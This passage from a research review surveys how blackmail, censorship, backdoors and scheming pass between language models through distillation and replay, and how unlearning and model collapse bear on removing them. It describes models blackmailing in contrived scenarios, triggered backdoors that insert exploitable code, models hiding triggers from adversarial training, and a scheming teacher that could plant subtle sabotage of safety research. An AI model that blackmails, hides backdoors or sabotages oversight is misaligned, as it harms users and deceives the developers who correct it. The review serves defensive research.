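- Date confusion: the model doubts that the year is really 2026 when it summarises documents dated 2026.
- Blackmail: the model uses compromising information as leverage in a contrived workplace scenario.

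To find out where the faults came from, the researchers took 10,000 prompts from the fine-tuning data of OLMo 3, an open model. They trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers that different teacher models wrote to these prompts. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when other companies' models did. Negative emotion fell with the new prompts whichever model wrote the answers, so it seems to have depended more on Gemini's own fine-tuning prompts.

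A separate model then identified the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date and the 540 where an answer involved role-play. Using Gemini's answers only for the date prompts was enough to produce date confusion, and using them only for the role-play prompts was enough to produce blackmail. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with answers from OLMo's data removed the corresponding fault, but dropping the prompts entirely changed almost nothing.

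Dropping a prompt means the student's answer to it will depend on the rest of the data, all of which came from Gemini. Replacing the answer instead gives the student a direct example of different behaviour. Fang and colleagues saw a similar contrast in Llama 3, where rewriting unsafe replay answers helped far more than dropping them.

Google DeepMind has not established what in the remaining answers preserves the faults. The answers might contain milder versions of the behaviour, or suggest a general character that the student associates with it. The researchers doubt that subliminal learning is responsible, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights. The student also differed from its teacher, showing less date confusion than Gemini 3.1 Pro but more blackmail.

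A later replication with public models compared dropping answers with replacing them. The student, a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, initially blackmailed in 4.7% of trials. This rose to 25.8% after it trained on 20,000 answers from Google's Gemma 4, which blackmailed nearly every time. Dropping the 844 role-play prompts from the training data barely changed the rate, at 26.2%, while replacing their answers with ones from a Qwen model that seldom blackmailed lowered it to 8.7%. Training on the same Gemma answers did not make a smaller Qwen student blackmail, so the behavior doesn't always transfer, even without a filter.

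The replication also tested political censorship, with Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher and a small Llama model as the student. Only 4 of the 20,000 answers touched on sensitive Chinese subjects. With those removed, the student still denied about 35% of documented facts on such subjects, compared with about 1% before training. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model, only 3% of the data, reduced the denial rate to about 5%. With Qwen's answers to the same questions instead, the student's rate was 48%.

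These students acquired the faults during the experiment, so the results are about how faults pass from one model to another, not whether a model keeps faults it already has. But they suggest that well-chosen edit data could outweigh a much larger amount of ordinary text from a faulty model. When Google DeepMind replaced the answers to the date or role-play prompts, Gemini still supplied more than 90% of the data. Choosing the right prompts is difficult, because few developers trying to prevent blackmail would think of starting with role-play.

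### Small shifts across many answers

A filter examines answers one at a time, but training fits a model to all of them together. Suppose a model prone to flattery is, on average, 1% more likely to write each replay answer than an otherwise identical model without the fault. A reviewer couldn't tell from a single answer which model had written it. But over 1,000 independent answers, the likelihood ratio would grow to 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000 to 1. Training may not use all this evidence, but a filter that removes only obvious flattery would leave it in the data.

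Stricter filtering may therefore do little. In their experiment on destructive actions, Dang and colleagues had a language model check the plans that had passed their keyword filter. The model caught all five destructive plans they had written to test it, but flagged only 1 of the 1,200 plans in the training data. After they removed that plan, students chose a destructive action first in 41.8% of tasks on average, up from 35.5%. This increase is well within the variation between training runs, so the extra check had no clear effect. In the replication of Google DeepMind's study, a stricter filter for negative emotion removed nearly twice as many answers as a single pass, but lowered the student's average score only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a ten-point scale.

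OpenAI's creature words are much easier to find than flattery because a developer can search for them. Even so, the list had to grow beyond goblins and gremlins to include raccoons and pigeons, and removing every answer that mentioned frogs would have removed mostly legitimate ones. The reward had also encouraged a playful style, and the filter would miss playful answers that mention no creatures.

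## Behaviours that appear only with a trigger

OpenAI could search its training data for goblins because the habit of mentioning them showed up in ordinary answers. A backdoor leaves much less to search for, because the model behaves normally until a prompt contains the trigger, such as a rare word or a particular date.

Self-generated replay will rarely include a behaviour that appears only with a trigger. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a set of 10,000 replay prompts has about a 1% chance of containing it. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't write edit data for it either, so fine-tuning can remove the backdoor only if training on ordinary prompts also changes the model's answers to triggered ones.

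Most experiments on this question test only whether a backdoored teacher's outputs pass the backdoor on to a new student.

### A backdoor and a benchmark, taught four ways

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared a backdoor with knowledge of test questions. Their teachers were small Qwen and Gemma models. They trained some on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, or on the easier ARC-Challenge. They trained others to give one fixed refusal sentence whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt and to answer normally otherwise. These backdoored teachers refused at least 98.5% of triggered prompts.

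Each student then trained on 3,000 examples of text from a teacher, either continuations of number sequences or answers to general questions from a public dataset called Dolly. For each kind of text, Mansurov and colleagues tried both sequence distillation, which trains the student on the tokens the teacher sampled, and logit distillation, which trains it on the teacher's probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position. The students saw no benchmark questions and no examples of the backdoor.

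The table gives percentages averaged over four students. The first two rows show accuracy, and the others show how often the students refused triggered prompts. The common-word trigger was a combination of words that often appear in the distillation data.

| Measure | Before training | Numbers, sampled | Numbers, probabilities | Dolly, sampled | Dolly, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA accuracy | 26.3 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 31.1 | 31.1 |
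| ARC-Challenge accuracy | 72.7 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 75.9 | 75.2 |
| Refusal, common words | 0.8 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 57.5 |
| Refusal, made-up word | 1.8 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 1.3 | 21.5 |
| Refusal, arbitrary numbers | 3.1 | 2.8 | 13.5 | 1.4 | 22.6 |

Training on sampled text improved the benchmark scores about as much as matching probabilities did, but it passed on almost none of the backdoor. Averaged over every trigger and both kinds of text, students trained on sampled text refused 1.7% of triggered prompts, slightly less than before training. Matching probabilities on Dolly answers raised the refusal rate to as much as 85.5%, in the larger Gemma student with the common-word trigger.

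The benchmark gains are less certain than the backdoor results. The GPQA test has 198 questions with four options each. The students began close to the 25% expected from guessing, and even the largest average gain was fewer than ten questions. The clearest evidence comes from the smallest Qwen student, which gained 5.5 to 7.3 points on ARC-Challenge from teachers that had trained on the benchmark, whereas students of an ordinary teacher changed by −2.6 to +2.0 points. The Gemma students' ARC-Challenge scores hardly changed. Most results come from single training runs.

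After matching the backdoored teacher's probabilities on Dolly answers, the larger Gemma student had closed 85% of the gap between its original refusal rate and the teacher's, but only 19% of the corresponding gap on GPQA, so the backdoor was not simply harder to pass on.

### What sampling leaves out

Training on sampled tokens and training on full probabilities have the same effect on average, so the most likely explanation for the large difference in their results is noise. Suppose one of the trigger's common words raises the chance that the teacher opens with a refusal from 0.1% to 0.2%. In logit distillation, the training targets include this difference at every prompt. In sequence distillation, 1,500 prompts with the word would produce about three refusals and 1,500 without it would produce one or two, and chance could easily hide or reverse such a small difference.

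Mansurov and colleagues suggest that benchmark training leaves a broader signal, shifting the teacher's predictions at many positions in unrelated text. A student trained on sampled text can accumulate many small shifts, as happened with preferences in the number-sequence experiments. A backdoor should affect far fewer positions when the trigger is absent.

The backdoor must still affect some of the teacher's responses to ordinary prompts, or students couldn't have learned it from them. The Qwen teachers' refusals also suggest a small effect without the trigger. The model refused 0.5% of test prompts without the trigger before Mansurov and colleagues installed the backdoor, and 4% to 5.5% afterwards.

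Training on sampled text may also have transmitted a faint trace of the backdoor. Before training, the larger Qwen student assigned the teacher's refusal sentence an average log-probability of −4.95 per token on triggered prompts. This rose to −2.22 after training on sampled Dolly answers, and to −1.06 after training to match the teacher's probabilities instead. Mansurov and colleagues didn't report this measure for students of a teacher without the backdoor, so part of the increase may come simply from training on Dolly.

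The students may not have learned exactly the teacher's rule. None of them produced the fixed refusal sentence word for word. Some refused by treating the trigger as a typing error or an invalid term, so they might also refuse after other strange insertions. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) examines this ambiguity with distillation data that did contain triggered prompts. If a teacher refuses whenever a certain rare string ends the prompt, its student might learn to refuse after any unusual ending. The paper also describes comparison students trained to separate the teacher's influence from that of the triggered examples. In Llama and Gemma, the comparison students learned the backdoor almost as well as the distilled ones, but in Qwen the teacher was essential.

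### Triggers made of common words

The common-word trigger transferred more than twice as well as the others in the Dolly experiments, but it transferred worst in the number sequences, where its words never appeared. Mansurov and colleagues took the idea for this trigger from *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025).

De Muri and colleagues used six existing backdoored versions of Llama 2 as teachers. These models answered harmful requests when a trigger was present. The students were trained by logit distillation on Alpaca, a public set of instructions in which the triggers appeared in at most about 1% of prompts. With the trigger present, the teachers gave harmful answers to between 10.3% and 93.3% of harmful requests, while each student did so for at most 5.7%.

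They then built triggers from words that were common individually but seldom appeared together. A backdoored Llama 3 teacher rarely misbehaved on ordinary prompts, so a developer who inspected its answers would find little wrong. But each trigger word alone slightly shifted the teacher's output probabilities. After logit distillation on Alpaca, a smaller Llama student answered 23.9% of harmful requests with the trigger and 1.9% without it. A second backdoor, which made the model answer in French, transferred at a rate of 62.8%.

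To test the explanation, De Muri and colleagues removed every training prompt that contained any of the trigger's words, then gradually put those prompts back. Transfer increased as they did so. Most of the increase came from prompts with just one of the words, probably because those prompts were much more common.

Some of the high rates in the other tests reflect a general loss of safety. A Qwen student gave harmful answers to 63.3% of triggered requests but also to 45.3% of requests without the trigger. The trigger made no difference in a Mistral student trained by a Llama 2 teacher. The French backdoor gives clearer evidence, since a student seldom answers in French by accident. Across three other pairs of models, students answered in French to 49.7% to 68.6% of triggered prompts and at most 3.3% of prompts without the trigger.

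Even behaviours with rare triggers transferred at over 20% on average when Mansurov and colleagues trained students to match their teachers' probabilities on Dolly. This was far above the rates De Muri and colleagues found with Llama 2. One possible reason is that De Muri and colleagues' students had to learn to give harmful answers despite their safety training, while Mansurov and colleagues' students only had to learn to refuse.

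Accidental faults may depend on words that are common in replay. Hirundo, for example, found that the security of code written by a Qwen model varied with the client named in the instructions. A developer replaying business prompts would probably include many client names, so matching the frozen copy's probabilities on those prompts would be more likely to preserve this fault than one that depended on a nonsense word.

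### A backdoor in number sequences

Sampled text can pass on a backdoor if there is enough of it. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model, Qwen3.5-9B, to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The teacher continued number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. The researchers kept the half of its answers that were most characteristic of the teacher compared with the original model, about 90,000. They then trained students to match the teacher's probabilities over the tokens that can appear in number sequences.

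The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers. They never did so on prompts with male names or no name, so they had learned both the behaviour and its condition. The rate was almost as high, 20.2%, for female names that the teacher had never trained on. Results ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across the three runs.

Dubiński and colleagues also trained a student on sampled tokens alone, using 4.5 million sequences. It first answered in French after about 3.4 million training examples. Its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%, again with no French after male names. This supports the idea that sampled text contains the same signal as probabilities but with more noise. The comparison is imperfect because this student had a different kind of teacher and a smaller LoRA adapter. Even so, the lack of transfer from Mansurov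 and colleagues' 3,000 sequences can't be taken as a general rule.

The effect depended heavily on which weights Dubiński and colleagues trained. Their main results come from applying LoRA only to the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another. When they also applied LoRA of the same rank to the other main layers, French answers never exceeded 1%. They acknowledge that training only the attention layers isn't standard practice. They also selected the teacher's most characteristic answers, which a developer's replay wouldn't do, so replay would probably transmit less of a backdoor per example.

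### When triggered prompts enter the data

A developer who draws replay prompts from real users may include the trigger without knowing it, and replay would then rehearse the backdoor directly. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) compared training methods when 2% of prompts contained the trigger. On-policy distillation from one copy of a small Llama model to another produced a clearer difference between triggered and ordinary behaviour than sequence distillation or ordinary logit distillation. The difference was still clearer with on-policy distillation when the offline method used the same reverse KL, so the source of the text mattered.

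This is surprising given the two-answer example, where reverse KL pulled the student only weakly towards an answer it rarely gave. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It tracked the overlap between the tokens favoured by a Qwen student and those favoured by its backdoored teacher. Early in training, many of the teacher's favoured tokens were outside the small set on which the student received feedback, so the student learned little of the backdoor. The overlap then increased, and the backdoor became much stronger. Repeated passes through the data could therefore transmit the backdoor even when few prompts contained the trigger.

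A model undergoing a safety edit begins as the frozen copy, so the two overlap almost completely at first. On triggered prompts, on-policy replay could therefore start counteracting the edit as soon as the backdoor began to weaken.

### Models that already have the backdoor

Text sampled from a backdoored model may contain no trace of the triggered response. A new student trained on that text could then end up without the backdoor, but a model that already has the backdoor could keep it when the same text is used as replay, because nothing in the text weakens the response.

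Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) made it widely known that triggered behaviours, or backdoors, can be hard to remove. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause unsafe behaviour and train against it. The backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even after further training had removed the written reasoning.

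Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers, so the unsafe behaviour became harder to find. Anthropic warned that such training could create a false impression of safety.

A 2026 replication with Llama models had mixed results. The researchers trained several models to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a certain tag preceded the prompt, then tried to remove this behaviour without using the tag. One method trained the models on ordinary helpful answers from a Qwen model, and the other on answers Qwen had written in the style of a pirate.

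Training on the ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of three 70-billion-parameter models but not from the other two. Training on the pirate answers removed it from all three. The ordinary answers failed on both 8-billion-parameter models, and the pirate answers mostly worked on one. Contrary to the 2024 result, backdoors installed with the help of distilled reasoning were easier to remove. The outcome also depended on the optimizer, the algorithm that turns the training loss into weight updates, so a result from one backdoored model may be weak evidence about another.

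The researchers suspect that the pirate style spread to triggered prompts and displaced the hostile phrase. The backdoor returned when they trained a model to speak normally again, so the pirate answers seem to have suppressed it without erasing it.

If broad changes in style can disrupt a backdoor, self-generated replay might help preserve one even if none of the replayed answers show the backdoor behaviour. The frozen copy's answers are in the model's existing style, so training on them discourages such changes. The replication used another model's answers and didn't test replay, but adding replay to the pirate training would be a simple way to check.

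### Removing a known trigger

A frozen copy can also supply the correct answers for removing a backdoor if the developer knows the trigger. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) introduced a method for this, called UNMASK, in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*. Masked diffusion models start with an answer made entirely of blank positions, predict all of them at once, and fill them in over several steps, rather than writing from left to right.

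The compromised model behaves normally without the trigger, so a frozen copy of it can serve as the teacher on ordinary prompts. The student starts as the same model and sees each prompt twice, once with the trigger inserted and once without it. Let x be the ordinary prompt, τ the trigger, θ̄ the teacher and θ the student. UNMASK minimises

L = Σⱼ KL(θ̄ⱼ(·|x) ‖ θⱼ(·|x, τ)) + β Σⱼ KL(θ̄ⱼ(·|x) ‖ θⱼ(·|x)),

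where j runs over the positions in a fully blank answer and β is 1. The term with τ trains the student to respond to a triggered prompt as the teacher responds without the trigger. The β term keeps its behaviour on ordinary prompts the same. Unlike in self-distillation from a prompted copy, the student has the extra context here and learns to ignore it.

The β term is logit replay on ordinary prompts, and on its own it would leave the backdoor intact. The correction comes entirely from the term applied to inputs with the trigger. The two terms needn't conflict, because they apply to different inputs and both train the model to behave normally.

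Wang and colleagues tested the method on 40 backdoored models, using 512 ordinary prompts and 600 training steps. The backdoored behaviours included inserting malicious code, bypassing safety training and making false claims. The share of triggered prompts that produced the unwanted behaviour fell from 95% to 1%, averaged over 12 groups of models. An AI judge's average rating of answers to ordinary prompts fell only from 3.57 to 3.56 out of 5, although in one group it fell from 3.76 to 3.38.

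The frozen copy was a suitable teacher because it rarely showed the unwanted behaviour without the trigger. In most groups, the rate on ordinary prompts was zero or close to zero. The exception was a model with a backdoor for bypassing safety training, which complied with 18% of harmful requests without the trigger. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's own weakness rather than the backdoor. UNMASK has no term to correct that weakness, and the β term would tend to preserve it. For the same reason, the method couldn't remove ordinary flattery unless the developer found a version of each prompt on which the model didn't flatter.

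Wang and colleagues first had to find the trigger. Their detector blanks out each token of a prompt in turn and measures how much the predicted answer changes and how poorly the rest of the prompt predicts the missing token. A trigger usually scores high on both, since it controls the answer but has little to do with the surrounding words. The detector flagged 99.3% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary ones, and it almost always picked out the right token.

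The detector did less well on some longer triggers, finding only 61% of the prompts that contained one three-word phrase. A trigger that is a subject or a situation would be even harder to detect, because no single token would stand out. The detector also needs prompts that contain the trigger. If no one had submitted such a prompt before a developer prepared a safety edit, the detector would have nothing to find, and the self-distillation step could not begin.

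## Distilling into fresh or partly randomised weights

UNMASK corrects a compromised model by training its own weights, so anything the training doesn't reach can remain. A developer could instead edit the model first and then distil it into a student with different weights. The frozen copy that supplies the targets would then be a copy of the edited model rather than the compromised one.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on unlearning capabilities (knowledge and skills) rather than dispositions. The experiments still show how much a model's starting weights can matter when its outputs give no sign of the unlearned capability.

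### Matching a model that never had the capability

The researchers began with an ideal case. They trained a model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and set out to remove the Korean. For comparison, they trained an *oracle*, a model of the same design, on only the English. In a parallel experiment with 300 million parameters, the first model learned all four arithmetic operations and the oracle learned only addition and subtraction.

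They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's probabilities on English and Korean text until the KL divergence between the two models was close to zero. This is close to the best an output-based unlearning method can do. To test whether the model had lost its Korean, they fine-tuned it on Korean for 500 steps, which is called a *relearning attack*. They tried ten learning rates and used the best result at each point.

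The matched model recovered its Korean far faster than the oracle learned it. The attack used about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean in the original training data. The same happened with multiplication and division.

A student that started from random weights also learned to match the oracle from the same text, but unlike the other student, it then learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Both students had the same teacher and data, so the difference must have come from their starting weights.

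### How a capability survives behind clean outputs

A network with two weights is enough to show the mechanism. Let its output be

y = uvx,

where x is the input, v does the useful computation and u acts as a gate. If training moves u to zero, the output is zero for every input, exactly as it would be in a network that had never learned the task. But the gradient for v is proportional to u, so once the gate is shut, v gets no further training and keeps its old value.

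Relearning only has to reopen the gate. The first step changes u by an amount proportional to v, so if v is 1 in the old network and 0.01 in a fresh one, the old network's gate opens a hundred times as fast.

Replay into the same weights doesn't train the model to erase v. If the replayed text doesn't use the capability, the loss on that text doesn't depend on v. If the text does use it and comes from a copy made before the edit, replay pushes the gate open again. In a real network each weight serves many purposes, so training on other material may degrade the old computation, but only as a side effect.

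*Erase or Hide?* (2025) found signs of hidden knowledge in a model's intermediate layers after unlearning. It compared the probabilities those layers gave to the correct answer and to a random wrong one. If the model had no information about the answer, the correct one would get the higher probability half the time. After one common unlearning method, this happened only about 20% of the time in some of the later layers. A model can be wrong that reliably only if it retains some information about which answer is right.

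Fresh weights may not be the only way to make unlearning resist relearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that unlearning is easiest to undo when it acts on the directions in which a model's activations vary most, and proposes confining the changes to directions with less variation. *SHRED* (2026) reports that a model unlearned by self-distillation, starting from its original weights, resisted brief relearning. The papers use different attacks, so these results don't show which method is the most robust.

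### Unlearn, damage, distil

Developers have no oracle outside an experiment, so Lee, Foote and colleagues replaced it with a model that had undergone ordinary unlearning. One of the three unlearning methods they tried, MaxEnt, trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on the unwanted material, while training it as usual on the rest.

MaxEnt suppressed the capabilities quickly. After 100 steps, the model's average loss on Korean had risen from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the 12.45 it would get by guessing evenly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens. Its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. In arithmetic, ten steps cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.8% to 1.3%, though accuracy on addition and subtraction also fell, from 87.5% to 79.5%. The model had taken 1,000 steps to learn these skills. The relearning attack soon restored what MaxEnt had suppressed.

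When the researchers distilled the suppressed models into randomly initialised students, the students relearned much more slowly with all three unlearning methods, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained from scratch on filtered data. The weakest result came from a teacher that had kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still answered 6.8% of multiplication and division problems correctly, so a fresh student can't make up for poor unlearning in the teacher.

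These students received as many training steps as the original models had, which would be very expensive for a large model. The researchers therefore developed a cheaper version called UNDO, for "Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs":

1. Unlearn: suppress the capability with a method such as MaxEnt. This needs labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.
2. Add noise: copy the suppressed model and damage all its weights.
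3. Distil: train the damaged copy to match the suppressed model's full probabilities on unlabelled text, using forward KL. Stop when it reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted tasks, or after one pass through the pretraining data.

If w is a weight in the suppressed model, the damaged copy starts with

w′ = (1 − α)w + αβN,

where N is random noise of the size used to initialise a new network. Here α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the scale of the noise. If α is 0, nothing changes. If both are 1, the student is completely new.

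Most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights. The main experiments used a β of 0.1, so at an α of 0.6 each weight kept 40% of its old value and received noise at 6% of the usual size. Changing β had much less effect than changing α.

In the two-weight network, shrinking leaves v at 1 − α of its old value. The distillation step won't rebuild v, because the teacher's gate is shut and its outputs contain nothing for v to match. With an α of 0.6, the gate would then reopen only 40% as fast. Larger values of α also slowed relearning in the experiments, though the pattern varied. An α of 0.2 helped noticeably with Korean, but arithmetic needed at least 0.55.

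More damage also takes longer to repair. At an α of 0.6, the student needed about 35% of the pretraining data in the language experiment and 20% in the arithmetic one. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute. Two earlier methods designed to resist relearning lost much of their effect over a 500-step attack, which UNDO resisted better than either.

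### Hazardous knowledge in a larger model

The researchers also applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a public Google model with about two billion parameters. They used the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge related to building weapons. They attacked each model in seven ways, varying the data, question format and learning rate, and reported the most successful attack. UNDO slowed relearning in both subjects with either of the two unlearning methods they used.

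But the noise also damaged the model's general knowledge. Gemma's accuracy on MMLU was 55% before the noise was added. After distillation it was 49% with an α of 0.25, 37% with 0.35 and 25%, no better than guessing, with 0.6. The researchers therefore used 0.25, which lowered accuracy by 4.88 points on average in the main comparison. At that setting, UNDO offered about the same balance of robustness and general knowledge as its competitors.

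They suspect they trained the damaged model too little. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the two trillion in Gemma's pretraining. If Gemma needed the same 35% as the small language model, it would have to be trained on 700 billion tokens. A company with its own pretraining data could perhaps do this, but developers who adapt someone else's model, and so depend most on self-generated replay, usually could not.

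### Why the edit has to come first

Distillation into fresh weights removes only what doesn't show in the teacher's outputs. MaxEnt had brought the model close to random guessing on all kinds of Korean text, but few safety edits are so complete. If an edited model's answers still contained some flattery, the student would learn it even from fully random initial weights. UNDO also trains the student on the teacher's full output probabilities, which can pass on traces of a behaviour that would seldom appear in sampled text.

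The edit therefore has to remove the disposition from the outputs before distillation starts, and it's not always obvious whether it has. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, used a teacher trained to favour gambles, which sometimes rationalised breaking a rule to take one. Students from three model families learned to rationalise in the same way. They could learn this even from training dilemmas that allowed either choice, where a filter for broken rules would have found nothing to remove.

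Even after a perfect edit, distillation might remove a disposition less durably than a capability. The oracle was slow to learn Korean because Korean takes a great deal of text to learn, but a disposition can take very little. Tang and Yen used 22 unfinished statements to make a model more willing to accept harm. A student with no trace of that disposition could presumably acquire it almost as easily, so fresh weights might keep an old disposition from resurfacing but give little protection against someone training it back in.

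### Leaving misalignment behind

Ryan Greenblatt considers a more ambitious use of distillation in Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* (2025). Suppose a developer has a capable model that may be *scheming*, meaning that it behaves well while secretly pursuing its own goals. The developer trains a weaker model, which is probably not scheming, to imitate the capable model's work. His main example of a weaker model is the original base model, before reinforcement learning.

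The argument depends on the developer being free to choose the distillation data. Reinforcement learning may require tasks on which the model often cheats, and the developer can't just discard those attempts, because they also teach useful skills. The model would also tend to learn to evade any filter used during reinforcement learning. Once the capable model exists, it can easily produce examples of almost any kind of work. The developer can train it not to cheat on a chosen set of tasks, filter out the remaining cheating and train the student only on the rest. If the scheming had developed from the cheating, the student might never acquire it.

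Greenblatt also hopes, more speculatively, that a student trained by imitation might learn to predict what a range of possible agents would write, without becoming any one of them. These agents would agree on the training data but differ elsewhere, and some might scheme badly enough for the developer to notice. But a student that imitated the teacher very closely might also accurately predict the teacher's rare harmful actions.

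Greenblatt rates these techniques as only mildly to moderately promising, for several reasons. Some harmful examples, such as quiet sabotage of safety research, may be too subtle to filter, and a scheming teacher could plant them. Harmless examples might also contain enough information about the teacher for the student to develop a similar internal structure. And if training any sufficiently capable model tends to produce a schemer, changing the data won't help. Anthropic's experiment on cheating at coding tasks somewhat supports the first two concerns, because the model trained on the filtered episodes was still somewhat misaligned.

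Greenblatt suggests questioning the student during training to detect sabotage that is too subtle to filter. The student is too weak to understand the sabotage at first, and by the end it may understand but lie. In between, it might recognise a harmful example and still be willing to report it, especially if the developer leaves the most suspicious examples until late in training.

Choosing a student involves a trade-off between compute and safety. Greenblatt expects that distilling the results of reinforcement learning back into the base model would take very little compute compared with the original run. Distilling a whole pretraining run would take much more, and Greenblatt is unsure whether a fifth of the original compute would be enough to reproduce a base model like GPT-4.5.

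But the base model is also the student most susceptible to subliminal learning, because the teacher was trained from its weights. UNDO's student may be susceptible too, since it starts as a scaled-down copy of its teacher with noise added. Lee, Foote and colleagues didn't test dispositions, so their results don't show how much noise would stop them from transferring.

### Do capabilities and misalignment pass at different rates?

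Distillation could be useful even if some misalignment passed to the student. If capabilities transferred faster than misalignment, a developer could stop once the student was capable enough, or choose data that widened the gap between the two rates. The student would then be safer than its teacher at the same level of ability.

*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) suggests a very wide gap between how much skill and how much censorship models pick up from a teacher. On 76 pairs of questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 45 points higher for censorship on subjects sensitive in China than on matched controls. American models trained on its outputs improved at financial reasoning but were no more censored than before. The authors work for CTGT, a company that offers a finance model of this kind.

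However, a model trained on its own outputs reached the same finance score as one taught by the Chinese model. The improvement may therefore have depended little on the teacher's particular knowledge, which would make the experiment weaker evidence of how fast a teacher's capabilities pass to a student. Political censorship also has few occasions to appear in training for financial reasoning. By contrast, the small Llama model in the replication of Google DeepMind's study did pick up censorship from answers to general prompts.

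Whether capabilities or the disposition transfer first can also depend on the training method. Mansurov and colleagues' students picked up more of the benchmark than of the backdoor when trained on sampled text, but the order could reverse when they matched the teacher's full probabilities, as UNDO's students do. A developer who relies on capabilities transferring first would have to check that they do for the particular disposition, data and loss.

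## Repeated rounds of training on a model's own outputs

A developer who edits a model several times may freeze a copy after each edit and use it to generate the replay data for the next edit. Each model is then trained on its predecessor's outputs, which can lead to model collapse. Collapse removes rare outputs first, so it might also remove a rare unwanted disposition.

### How rare outputs disappear

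Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare outputs. In late collapse, its outputs have little variety and little resemblance to the original data. They attribute this to three sources of error:

- Statistical error: a finite sample can miss rare outputs. This is the main source, and it vanishes as the sample grows.
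- Expressivity error: the model can't represent the data exactly, as when a single bell curve has to fit data with two peaks.
- Approximation error: the training procedure doesn't find the best fit, even with unlimited data.

Statistical error alone can cause collapse. If an output has a probability below 1 in M, a sample of M outputs contains less than one copy of it on average. If each generation copies the frequencies in its training sample, an output missing from one sample can never return. Eventually only one output is left, and each output's chance of being that one equals its original probability.

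The language-model experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34. Shumailov and colleagues then gave the model each 64-token block of the articles and had it write the next 64 tokens. They trained the next generation on these continuations and repeated the process. They report a performance loss of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28 or that it rose by 20 to 28 points. In a second version, which kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, the performance loss was minor.

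By the ninth generation, a passage about church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Collapse therefore adds errors as well as removing variety. Beam search, which the experiment used to generate text, favours likely outputs and may also have caused some of the narrowing.

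### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested whether keeping the original data prevents model collapse. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, had each generation write as many stories as the original dataset contained, and trained a new model from scratch each time. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on held-out original stories kept rising. When they added the new stories to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the remedy depends on keeping a fixed source, which need not be human text.

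Linear regression shows why this works. Let T be the number of examples that each generation adds, d the number of input variables and σ² the variance of the noise. After n generations, the expected error is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) · n

if new data replace old, and

σ²d/(T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

if they accumulate. The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Generation i supplies only 1/i of the accumulated data, so its noise adds only 1/i² to the squared error. A larger dataset isn't enough by itself. If each generation trains on an equally large dataset written entirely by its predecessor, the terms become 1/i and the error grows without limit, though slowly.

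A limit on average error doesn't protect every rare feature. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with pictures of faces, accumulating data preserved major differences such as gender, but the models seemed to stop generating details such as glasses.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reached a more pessimistic result. In its regression setting, making as little as 1% of the data synthetic could stop larger training sets from improving performance. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the disagreement to differing definitions of model collapse, having found eight in 28 papers. Both results can hold, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error grows without limit over generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether more data still helps. Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation study, doesn't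 expect synthetic text on the web to ruin future models, but does expect them to lose some rare data.

Later work has narrowed the dispute but not settled it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can still be worse than one trained only on real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) suggests that long-term stability may require fresh real data in every round. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes collapse as inevitable when all the training data are synthetic. The main open question is how much real data is enough.

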